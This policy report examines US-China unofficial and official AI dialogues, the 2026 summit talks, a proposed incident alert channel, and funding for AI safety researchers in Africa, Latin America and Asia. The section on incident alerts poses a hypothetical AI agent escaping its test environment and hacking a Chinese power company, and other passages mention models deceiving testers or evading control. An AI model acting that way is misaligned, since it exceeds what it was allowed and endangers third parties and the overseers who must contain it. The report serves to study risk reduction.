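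The first six entries in the teams' side-by-side glossary include "lethality" and "autonomous weapons systems", according to Brookings. For an official who needs to know what the other side means by a word, a comparison of official definitions is more useful than a signed consensus statement, though less impressive.

Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, says in a Brookings podcast that some meetings in the seven-year series seemed to achieve nothing, while others brought sudden advances. If so, a donor who judges a dialogue after one or two sessions may stop funding it too soon. But an organiser could also use this argument to defend a dialogue that was making no progress.

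INHR, a non-profit, runs a dialogue with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association that has covered the combined risks of AI and biology. American and Chinese participants met in Thailand in May 2024. One American participant told the news site DefenseScoop, as quoted by Founders Pledge, that somebody at every meeting is probably collecting information on them. He said he did not mind, because a report through Chinese intelligence would reach officials faster. He and Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, brief former colleagues over a beer.

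Scott Singer, who helps lead the Carnegie Endowment's work on AI in China, convenes track 2 meetings, and the think tank also publishes studies of Chinese institutions. Visitors can learn from these studies which official to ask about a new rule, and the studies are also useful to people who don't attend dialogues.

AI also comes up in meetings on broader subjects. In October 2025, delegates discussed semiconductors at the eighth round of digital economy talks held by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and a Chinese partner, according to the committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese government agencies took part in a track 1.5 meeting with the Asia Society in August 2026 that had AI on its agenda.

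### Where official documents already overlap

Organisers can look for promising subjects in what each country tells its own citizens. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) draws on 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, read in the original languages, including regulations, technical standards and company papers. It leaves out international declarations, which governments write for foreign audiences.

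The researchers extracted 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American, and labelled each by the risk or policy it discussed. Two of the researchers then independently graded the overlap on each topic and settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing different groups together |
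| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; systems that are hard to interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

China and the United States seem to agree more about the risks of AI than about how to govern it. Seven of the eight risks showed at least moderate overlap, compared with seven of the twelve ways to govern AI. But the strongest agreement was on ordinary product quality, not the catastrophes that most concern the funders of IDAIS. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in China about AI systems evading human control, but much more discussion of it in the United States.

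Even where both countries named the same danger, they could mean different things by it. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked think tank, tested whether models would give out information about hazardous chemicals. It classed this information as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. Under President Biden's executive order on AI, the question was how much a model would help someone build a weapon, beyond what they could already find on the internet. A model that repeats a fact from a school textbook might fail the Chinese test and pass the American one. Specialists could sort out such differences in a closed meeting. Two CAICT employees, including the head of its AI institute, signed the Shanghai statement the following year, so IDAIS has reached some of the people who write China's tests.

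The American half of the study is now out of date because the researchers collected their documents in April 2024, and a large share of the American passages came from Biden's order, which President Trump has since rescinded. They also did not calculate how often the two graders agreed. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which has an interest in finding topics for dialogue. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, a related paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recommends that governments discuss dangerous capabilities directly and that track 2 meetings cover new approaches to safety.

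### How talks might reduce risk

Guest and colleagues hope that dialogues will spread concern about AI safety and prepare the way for deeper cooperation. Founders Pledge is more specific, describing seven ways dialogues could help, and the evidence for these varies widely.

Talks between scientists may correct one country's mistaken fears about another. After the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, Soviet officials took its remaining defensive research as a sign of a secret offensive programme, according to Ken Alibek, a senior scientist who later defected. The Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. Founders Pledge thinks more contact between experts might have prevented this. Such contact might also have failed, since officials who disbelieved a treaty might not have trusted visiting scientists either.

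Shanahan told NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that Chinese participants had begun to admit that China was behind in some areas of AI, while insisting that the two sides must talk. Serving officials would find that admission hard to make. The participants could also have been acting on instructions, so an American analyst would want to compare their statements with other evidence.

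Many organisers hope that meeting in person will reduce hostility. A 2006 review of studies found a correlation of -0.215 between contact with another group and prejudice against it, so contact accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in prejudice. Founders Pledge does not rely on this result, because many of the studies concerned students of different races and prejudice among diplomats rarely causes wars.

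Experts can also work out details that officials have no time for. R. David Edelman, the former White House official in the Brookings dialogue, says that people in government cannot hold 100-hour discussions or write 50-page studies of every question. The Pugwash black boxes are the classic example. None of the AI dialogues has yet published a technical solution of similar importance, though verification would be an obvious subject for one.

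Governments sometimes use unofficial, or track 2, meetings to try out an idea before committing to it. China cut off military talks with the United States in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran, formerly the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, told NPR that her side used track 2 meetings to suggest how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. The administration then negotiated through formal channels, and the two presidents agreed to restart the talks in November 2023. This is unusually good evidence because it comes from the official who used the channel and includes specific steps. However, Beran is now the incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several dialogues, and the case concerned military talks, not AI.

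Statistical evidence is weaker. The political scientist Tobias Böhmelt found that official mediation in conflicts was about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial mediators were also involved. But unofficial mediators may be more willing to join when a conflict already looks easy to settle, so their presence could be correlated with success without causing it. Founders Pledge gives the study little weight for this reason.

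Dialogues can also survive changes of government. The Brookings talks began under Trump in 2019, continued through the pandemic and Biden's presidency, and were still going under Trump in 2026. It is harder to show that this continuity has any effect. At a Pugwash-related meeting in Prague in 1967, Henry Kissinger learned that the Soviet Union feared friendship between the United States and China, which he later helped bring about as national security adviser. Founders Pledge concedes that Kissinger might well have had the idea without the meeting.

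Founders Pledge is most confident that dialogues can bring a neglected danger to leaders' attention. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista found that Soviet centralisation sometimes helped foreign scientists influence policy, because a general secretary who accepted their idea could overrule the army and the arms industry. China has a similar party structure, and Xi Jinping has centralised it further. But the approach can backfire if Chinese officials come to see AI safety as a foreign idea, or the dialogues as attempts to influence them. Founders Pledge would therefore prefer funders from neutral countries, but much of the documented funding is American.

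Scientists who already know each other could pass on messages quickly in a crisis. China-US Focus describes past expert exchanges that reviewed case studies and ran simulations, and calls the simulations especially valuable. No real AI crisis has tested these contacts, and officials may prefer a government channel, such as the AI incident line that Washington announced plans for in September 2026 (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, in *Before the first AI crisis*).

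### From statements to policy

All five IDAIS meetings ended with a statement, which shows that Chinese and Western scientists can agree on a text, but not that anyone will act on it. Signing requires little of the signatories and isn't binding. Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, and in May the company joined the safety commitments that leading developers made at a summit in Seoul. Those commitments were also voluntary, but they were more demanding because they applied to Zhipu's own models. Signing may be riskier for individuals. Guest and colleagues warn that people at home could accuse participants of improper dealings with an adversary and damage their careers.

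There is better evidence that Chinese leaders now use some of the same language. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi called for constant improvement in measures "to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford, describes this as Xi's first known mention of that risk in connection with AI. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) also said that AI must always remain under human control.

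Xi may not have meant the same thing by "human control" as the IDAIS scientists did. The DigiChina comments point to an essay, published in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech, that seems to count preserving human judgement and power as part of "human control". A government could pursue that goal by restricting what chatbots say, without doing anything about models that deceive their developers.

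Chinese leaders had other sources for the idea. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Hinton discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials at a conference in July 2025. At the same conference, Zheng Nanning, a Chinese scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that AI systems able to improve themselves could escape control. Zheng is not on any of the first four IDAIS lists, though he may have read the IDAIS statements. As a Chinese adviser with direct access to the leadership, he could have had more influence than Hinton, a visiting Nobel laureate.

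The London statement has the same problem. In mid-2026 Edelman and Hass listed cyberattacks and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups among the main concerns that Washington and Beijing share, much as the IDAIS scientists had done in April. By then, however, both governments could see that new models were good at hacking. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, says that the Oxford and Beijing statements have "informed" official negotiations, though this could simply mean that the negotiators had read them.

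The Venice signatories urged states to support AI safety institutes, and in February 2025 Chinese organisations launched a network that they present as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees the network as a sign that ideas about AI safety can spread between different political systems. The timing is consistent with the Venice appeal having influenced the launch, but Britain and the United States had already set up their institutes, so China had an obvious reason to want a body that could deal with them. No government has adopted the Beijing red lines in full.

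The strongest claim that these dialogues changed AI policy concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use them. Shanahan told NPR that this "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" at the track 2 level. The order of events supports him, since the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had announced the same position seven months earlier. Private donors had also funded the teams' talks for more than four years before the two governments held their first official meeting on AI.

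Shanahan took part in such talks, so he has a reason to think they mattered. The United States had already adopted the principle in its 2022 nuclear policy, so the dialogues could at most have helped persuade China. The agreement was also easy to make, because neither country was known to be planning to give a machine control of its nuclear weapons. Scott Kennedy, who runs economic dialogues with China at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told NPR that unofficial talks can gain time and lay the groundwork, but need some support from both governments to work.

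## Official US-China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and did not hold another round until 20 September 2026, in New York. The 28-month gap supports the claim that governments avoid the subject. The resumption of talks counts against it, especially since the US was tightening its chip controls and proposing new limits on research grants in the same months.

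### Geneva and Lima

President Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the Geneva talks at a summit in California in November 2023. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team, which raised the risks of advanced systems and complained about China's misuse of AI. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department, led the Chinese team. It objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. The meeting lasted a day, and the two governments published separate accounts of it.

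The two governments never held a second round, probably because each wanted to discuss something the other would not negotiate. China wanted relief from chip controls, which the Americans regarded as a non-negotiable security matter. With an American election approaching, Beijing also had little reason to commit to talks with an administration that might soon leave office. After Donald Trump returned in January 2025, tariffs dominated the relationship.

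In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This understanding was a sentence in each government's account of the meeting, with no means of verification. It left "control" undefined, so an AI system could still sort warning data and recommend a strike as long as a person gave the order. Concordia AI's newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with producing the understanding, while retired general Jack Shanahan credits years of unofficial dialogue. Both could have contributed, but neither account includes evidence of what changed Chinese officials' minds.

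### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Afterwards the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, called planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements. Yet the White House's list of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and poultry but not AI. Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took 18 weeks to begin.

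China Economic Net's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026) reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the New York meeting on 20 September, with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. It was their eighth round of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the two sides held their "first dialogue" on AI there. The ministry was counting only talks within the trade consultations, since the two sides had already discussed AI in Geneva.

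Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The governments announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, but reached no detailed agreement on AI. Each published its own wording, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House called the new body the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November". China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" and promised the exchange "in November". Despite the Chinese wording, the White House said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

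On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. A week later the talks were still due, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would extend the Lima understanding well beyond nuclear weapons. But Bessent first said the agreement covered "any military decisions" and then said it covered only the launch of a "major military operation". The second version would allow a general to approve an attack and leave drones to choose every target. The Chinese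 foreign ministry said Xi called for coordination and human control, but it described no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes notes in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue itself met in November. As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced a separate session. Officials may have held one quietly around the Shenzhen summit, treated the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, or missed the date. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The two governments are now willing to discuss AI at summits, but the only confirmed working-level talks of 2026 were part of a trade meeting.

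### Who leads, and what they leave out

Diplomats and technology officials held the Geneva talks, but the known leaders of the talks in 2026 have been economic officials. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, a ministry spokesperson, referred the question to "the competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *When will the first meeting of the China-US AI dialogue mechanism be held?*. This suggests that another part of the Chinese government is in charge, perhaps the commerce ministry, which had announced the New York talks.

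This arrangement gives AI the attention of people close to both presidents, but it also ties the dialogue to trade. Bessent, Greer and He spoke by video on 6 November, and the Chinese side expressed "serious concern" about recent American trade restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). Xinhua's summary does not mention AI. If the tariff truce collapsed, the same officials would have to keep the AI talks going through the dispute.

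In May, Bessent said the aim was to stop powerful models reaching "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. The agenda had grown by his November speech. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and to set up the direct alert channel. He also wanted to discuss how to keep the technology subject to human judgement.

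The September talks left out chip export controls, which had divided the two sides in Geneva. Leaving them out made it easier to meet, but on 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to tighten the controls again. Bessent saw no conflict, saying that an agreement on human involvement in military decisions had nothing to do with competition. He also argued that a technological lead was America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

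The announced agenda also does not include inspections or limits on how capable either country's AI may become. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The agenda therefore covers steps that each government could take without slowing its own developers.

### How an incident alert would work

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills, and the agent escapes its test environment and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese engineers would see an attack coming from American computers. Without an explanation, their government might conclude that the United States was preparing to cut off the power. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, has warned that either side could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack.

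With an alert channel, the company would tell Washington, and officials would decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. If it was, they would tell a designated office in Beijing what had happened and perhaps how to block the agent. Chinese officials could hold off retaliating while they compared the report with what their engineers were seeing.

The public statements leave most of this procedure open.

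| Part of the procedure | What the governments have made public |
|---|---|
| Which incidents to report | "Serious" ones, without a threshold |
| How quickly | Promptly, without a deadline |
| What the message must contain | Nothing |
| Who sends and receives it | Nothing |
| What the recipient should do | Nothing |

Berkowitz notes the first and third of these gaps, and EconoTimes notes the last two. Governments may have settled some of the details privately, but companies would still need to know what to report and to whom.

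Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", the direct link Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. The missile agreement of 1988 is a closer model for an alert system. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to announce each test of a long-range ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead and to give the planned date, launch area and impact area. Both sides knew what to report and when. AI incidents are harder to define because nobody schedules them, and a company may take weeks to discover that its model has caused one.

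A clear procedure would not make the messages believable. A government that had launched a cyberattack could falsely blame a runaway agent, so the recipient would want evidence, such as records of the agent's actions. Those records might reveal how capable the model was or how its developer tested it. The sender would also be admitting that the developer had lost control of its system, and might be tempted to wait and hope nobody noticed.

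Crisis communication also depends on the other side answering. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. An alert about a spreading cyberattack would be useful only if the office that received it had permission to reply within hours without political approval.

### Did private dialogues prepare the talks?

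Participants in private dialogues called for official talks months before the Beijing summit. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences urged the two governments in January 2026 to revive their official dialogue. At a security conference in Munich in February, Fu Ying, who has signed several IDAIS statements, called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

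On 12 May, the day before Trump's visit began, Xiao published narrow proposals for cooperation. Two of them resemble what the governments later announced.

| Xiao's proposal in May | Official position by 5 December |
|---|---|
| Communication about AI incidents | Agreed in September, details unpublished |
| Technical exchanges on safety evaluation | Expected, according to Bessent |
| Dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks | Not announced |
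| Joint or parallel exercises based on scenarios | Not announced |

The match is real, but the ideas are common. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai also proposed incident reporting and early warning that week, and rival powers have built hotlines since 1963. Any competent official asked for a modest first step on AI could have thought of one. A more unusual proposal, like the sealed seismic detectors from Pugwash, would be easier to trace to its source if it appeared in a government's plan. The governments have not announced any of the most distinctive IDAIS proposals, such as the Beijing red lines and an international body to verify them.

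The Chinese government could also have influenced the experts. Fu and Xiao both have ties to the state, so they may have known what the government was willing to discuss and prepared the public for it. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, described AI safety as a shared challenge for the two countries just before the summit. According to the newsletter, the experts' views are not official policy but do help shape the debate.

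The same doubt applies to the Institute for Security and Technology, one of the organisers that Founders Pledge funds. It visited in April 2026, only weeks before the summit. It may have given officials useful ideas, or it may have gone because it already expected AI to be on the agenda.

Private talks may also have influenced the Shenzhen understanding. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had already agreed on human oversight of AI-enabled weapons. At most, their work could have shown American officials that China might accept the principle. The officials did not need a dialogue to suggest it, because the Pentagon has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in its own autonomous weapons since 2012.

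The private dialogues alone cannot explain why official talks resumed in 2026, because those dialogues had continued throughout the 28-month gap. Alarm at new models explains the timing better. By that spring, both countries had a new reason to worry. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential Beijing think tank, cited Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic with strong hacking abilities, as an example of AI's rapid progress. Bessent's concern about criminals and terrorists obtaining powerful models also fits this explanation.

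A general improvement in relations probably also helped. Trump and Xi had planned as many as four meetings in 2026, and leaders who meet that often need agreements to announce. An AI dialogue was easy to agree to and required no concession on tariffs or chips.

The private meetings could still have played a smaller role. The leaders may have agreed to talk because they were alarmed, while years of unofficial discussion may have given their staff a list of safe subjects. The best evidence for that would be testimony from an official who took an idea from a private meeting into the negotiations, like Sarah Beran's account of how the military talks resumed in 2023. In their announcements about the 2026 AI talks, the two governments credit their presidents.

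### What private channels can still add

A Treasury secretary and a vice premier cannot personally work out which AI failures deserve an alert. Scientists and former officials could draft a list of incident types and test it in an exercise. One team would receive a vague message about a runaway agent, and the organisers would see whether the message calmed the team or alarmed it further. Neither government would have to defend the result. A foundation could pay for this with a modest grant, and the governments could adopt whatever worked.

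Private meetings do not depend on summits, and IDAIS met three times between the two rounds of official talks. If the new dialogue stops, such meetings can keep experts in touch, though the experts cannot deliver a formal warning on a government's behalf.

The bilateral channel excludes other countries. Neither the United States nor China has promised to tell Kenya if an American or Chinese model disrupts hospitals there. China says it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), while Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle the technology. Cai argues that AI governance must include the Global South. A private organiser can invite a Kenyan or Brazilian expert without first settling the dispute over global governance.

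Official talks do little for joint research. Government testers may compare methods, but the proposed limits on federal grants include no exception for professors who want to do the same. Official talks may also make some private meetings less candid. Once Beijing has a formal position on what counts as an AI incident, a Chinese academic may find it safer to repeat that position than to suggest a better one.

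## Paying for AI safety researchers in the Global South

A private organiser can invite a Kenyan expert to a three-day dialogue, but the expert still needs funding for the rest of the year. The rules on work with China rarely affect this kind of funding, because most safety researchers in Nairobi, Bangalore or Buenos Aires belong to no listed institution and a foundation doesn't need an export licence to pay their salaries. Public money for their work is scarce, and private money is limited too.

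### What a researcher needs

Researchers need a salary first, because a programmer who can test AI models can usually earn more by building products with them. They also need a mentor who knows which questions others have already answered, and in Latin America that mentor is often abroad. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a survey by a Brazilian researcher, found strong machine learning groups in the region's universities but no laboratory there devoted to technical AI safety.

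Access to models depends partly on money. Anyone can download an open model or pay to query a commercial one, but companies give only a few outside testers access to unreleased models, and a new group in Nairobi is unlikely to be among them.

A travel grant does not guarantee a visa. In June 2025 the United States barred most Sudanese citizens from entering, so a Sudanese researcher whose trip is fully funded may still miss a conference in New York.

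The budget below covers one year for a researcher in Nairobi at published prices. For full-time pay it uses the $3,000 a month in University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025), a call for fellows. The lean version doubles the $600 a month that a Buenos Aires scholarship pays for 20 hours a week, according to BAISH, the city's AI safety hub. Supervision, desk space and the lean computing figure come from the itemised costs of the Cape Town fellowship in Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, multiplied by four because the fellowship lasts three months. (Manifund is a website on which projects raise money in public.)

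The larger computing figure is the most an American fellowship offers each fellow, according to Opportunity Desk (2026). Manifund's *Centre for African AI Risk and Governance* is the source for the prices of a conference trip from Africa and an AI research tool.

| Item | Lean | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $14,400 | $36,000 |
| Share of a research manager | $7,380 | $7,380 |
| Desk space | $1,640 | $1,640 |
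| Computing | $1,640 | $10,000 |
| AI research tool | None | $2,400 |
| One conference trip to New York | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Fiscal sponsor's fee, 8 percent of the total | $2,353 | $5,167 |
| Total | $29,413 | $64,587 |

Both versions assume an unpaid mentor and leave out health insurance, employment taxes and visa fees. Even so, on the full budget, the usual cost of one dialogue session would pay for one and a half to nearly five years of a researcher's work.

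If an H100 chip rents for $2.50 an hour, $10,000 buys 4,000 hours, enough to run one chip continuously for five and a half months. The lean budget buys about four weeks, which is enough to test existing models but not to train a large one. *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship* offers up to $30,000 of computing per project in a programme of about three months, so researchers in Nairobi may have to choose smaller experiments than those in Singapore.

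### Cape Town and Nairobi

AI Safety South Africa, a small non-profit, ran the Cape Town fellowship from January to April 2026. The fellowship focused on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can work together without harmful conflict or collusion. More than 1,000 people applied, and the organisers accepted about 1 in 100, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

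Researchers from Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions mentored the ten fellows. One fellow built a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent can judge when to share private information with other agents. Two others made a tool to explore whether agents can faithfully represent people's views in a debate.

Each fellow's place cost about $20,500, which suggests a total of roughly $205,000. The organisers began with enough money for six fellows and wanted 12 to 15. The Cooperative AI Foundation, Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and a third private fund paid for the fellowships, and the cloud company Lambda donated computing time.

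AI Safety South Africa also has public money. Manifund lists $134,000 from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, for research on how to test models, and $117,000 for general support from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the group's largest listed private donor.

Kenya's ILINA Program looks for talented Africans early in their careers. Its 2026 fellowship combined weekly seminars from April to June with at least 20 hours of research a week from August to November. Fellows worked mostly from home on either governance or technical safety and received $5,000, according to the listing *Junior Research Fellowship*. Applicants had to have a degree or be about to finish one, and the technical track also required programming and quantitative skills.

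ILINA wants to raise the stipend to $12,000 to compete with other fellowships, according to Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*. ILINA's alumni have gone on to programmes including the research fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain.

Open Philanthropy recommended $294,000 to Cecil Abungu, who runs ILINA, for a fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermism is the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. In 2025 Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $369,000 for ILINA's general support, about 1 percent of that year's round. The fund sends the money through an American charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

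### Buenos Aires, Bogotá and the Indian hubs

The Buenos Aires hub, founded in 2024, has more than 250 members. Its part-time scholarship supported six people in late 2025 and was due to support 15 in the next round, according to Manifund's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*. Coefficient Giving pays for the scholarship. Members have published on monitoring a model's written reasoning and on tests for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, often after weekend research competitions.

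Apart Research, which organises such competitions, ran one in 17 cities across Latin America, Africa and Asia. Teams had 48 hours to write a short report. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, an account by the local organiser, gives a full budget of about $3,430, or $104 for each of the 33 people who came on the first day. Apart paid most of it. Twenty-five participants submitted a report, though most had never done safety research, and the hub won four of the 13 prizes and honorable mentions awarded worldwide.

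India's two hubs produced more reports than Bogotá but did less well. New Delhi submitted 21 projects and Bengaluru (Bangalore) 14, of which only four reached the top fifth of the 216 entries. Results from one weekend are weak evidence about Indian researchers in general. Mentoring may partly explain the difference, because Bogotá had experts available throughout the weekend and its organiser knew of no other hub that did. The organiser is asking donors for a full-time salary and so has an interest in this explanation.

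The main limit at the Bogotá hub was its organiser's time, rather than talent or money. The hub had 179 applicants and low costs, but the organiser was unpaid, had a full-time job and did not have enough free evenings for the work. A similar group in East Africa trained 40 people in 2025, of whom 22 finished. By late January 2026 it had raised none of the $5,000 it wanted, according to Kyalo's *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)*. Large foundations may find it hard to assess such small requests, since checking a new group can cost more than the grant.

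### AI Safety Asia

AI Safety Asia mainly works with officials and does not pay researchers a year's salary. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), which the organisation produced with Brookings, describes AI Safety Asia as a global non-profit founded in 2024. At its workshops, Southeast Asian leaders work through imagined crises, such as an accident with a misaligned AI system, and write response plans (Paris Peace Forum's *RAISE SEA* (2025)).

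The group raised $100,000 from private donors for a session on AI crises at the Indian government's February 2026 summit, according to Manifund's *AI Crisis Convening at India AI Impact Summit 2026*. Half of the basic $60,000 budget was for staff and contractors' time. The confirmed speakers included a Singaporean official and the chair of Tajikistan's AI council. A session like this can help researchers reach officials, but it doesn't fund their research.

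### How much of the money is for safety

Grants for "responsible AI" can make AI safety look better funded than it is. The Gates Foundation's *Qhala Trust* (2026) records $50,000 for an organisation in Nairobi to coordinate responsible AI projects in health, farming and other areas. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Universidad de San Andres* records $150,000 for an Argentine university to write guidelines on AI in the courts. Both projects could prevent harm, but neither is likely to help show whether a model deceives its testers.

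| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Cecil Abungu, for Anglophone Africa | $294,000 | Fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | ILINA | $369,000 | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | Programme at ITAM, Mexico | $390,155 | Research on catastrophic AI risks |
| Open Philanthropy | AI Safety South Africa | $117,000 | General support |
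| UK AI Security Institute | AI Safety South Africa | $134,000 | Research on testing models |
| Gates Foundation | Qhala Trust, Kenya | $50,000 | Responsible AI for development |
| Rockefeller Foundation | Universidad de San Andrés, Argentina | $150,000 | Guidelines for courts |

The four private grants in the table that support safety work total about $1.17 million, enough to pay one researcher for 18 years on the full budget. They paid for fewer years of research than that because they also covered organisers and courses. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* estimates that Coefficient has given roughly $800,000 to build safety research capacity in the region, including the ITAM grant. Coefficient's public records suggest that it gave around $400 million for AI safety worldwide in 2025 alone. Philanthropy may be the main source of money for this work, but it has filled little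 of the funding gap.

### Britain and Canada's programme

Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) run a large aid programme called AI for Development (AI4D). The two governments announced it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit as a £38 million partnership, according to AI4D. It has since grown to £63.6 million over five years, of which Britain provides £53 million.

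Most of this money is for using AI to help people in poorer countries. FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), a review of the programme's first year, counts 57 health projects. Other projects include a tool for growers of a Nigerian yellow pepper and a system that identifies mosquitoes by the sound of their wings. The programme also supported 19 graduate students and contributed to several African countries' AI strategies.

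Some of this could help safety researchers later. For example, a Ghanaian laboratory recorded people across the country reading the same scripts in English. A tester could use such recordings to check whether a voice assistant refuses dangerous requests as reliably when the speaker has a Ghanaian accent, but the programme's targets do not include such a test.

AI4D moved closer to AI safety work in October 2025, when Britain announced an African hub for AI safety, security and peace at the University of Cape Town. The UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* says the hub will train students and policymakers and develop tools that detect AI risks in several African languages. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* also lists democratic resilience among the hub's aims, so only part of the work will concern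 advanced AI. One of the hub's leaders, Jonathan Shock, also directs the university's AI initiative, which helped run the Cape Town fellowship. Public and private donors are therefore supporting overlapping groups of people.

On the same occasion, Britain announced a separate £2.75 million scheme for AI "evaluation", including £1 million of its own money. This is not safety funding, because the scheme pays for experiments on whether AI tools improve people's lives, such as by raising farmers' harvests, and not for safety tests. FCDO's *Launching AI for development science breakthroughs* introduces a newer British programme that uses AI to speed up scientific discovery and is also about development.

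### India and China

In March 2024 India's cabinet approved about 10,372 crore rupees, then worth $1.25 billion, for a national AI programme. The programme's "Safe and Trusted AI" part received 20.46 crore rupees, or roughly $2.5 million. That is 0.2 percent of the total but about twice the $1.17 million in private grants above, though it also pays for work on subjects such as bias and privacy. Spending on computing, by far the largest item, could help safety researchers if they can get time on the publicly subsidised chips.

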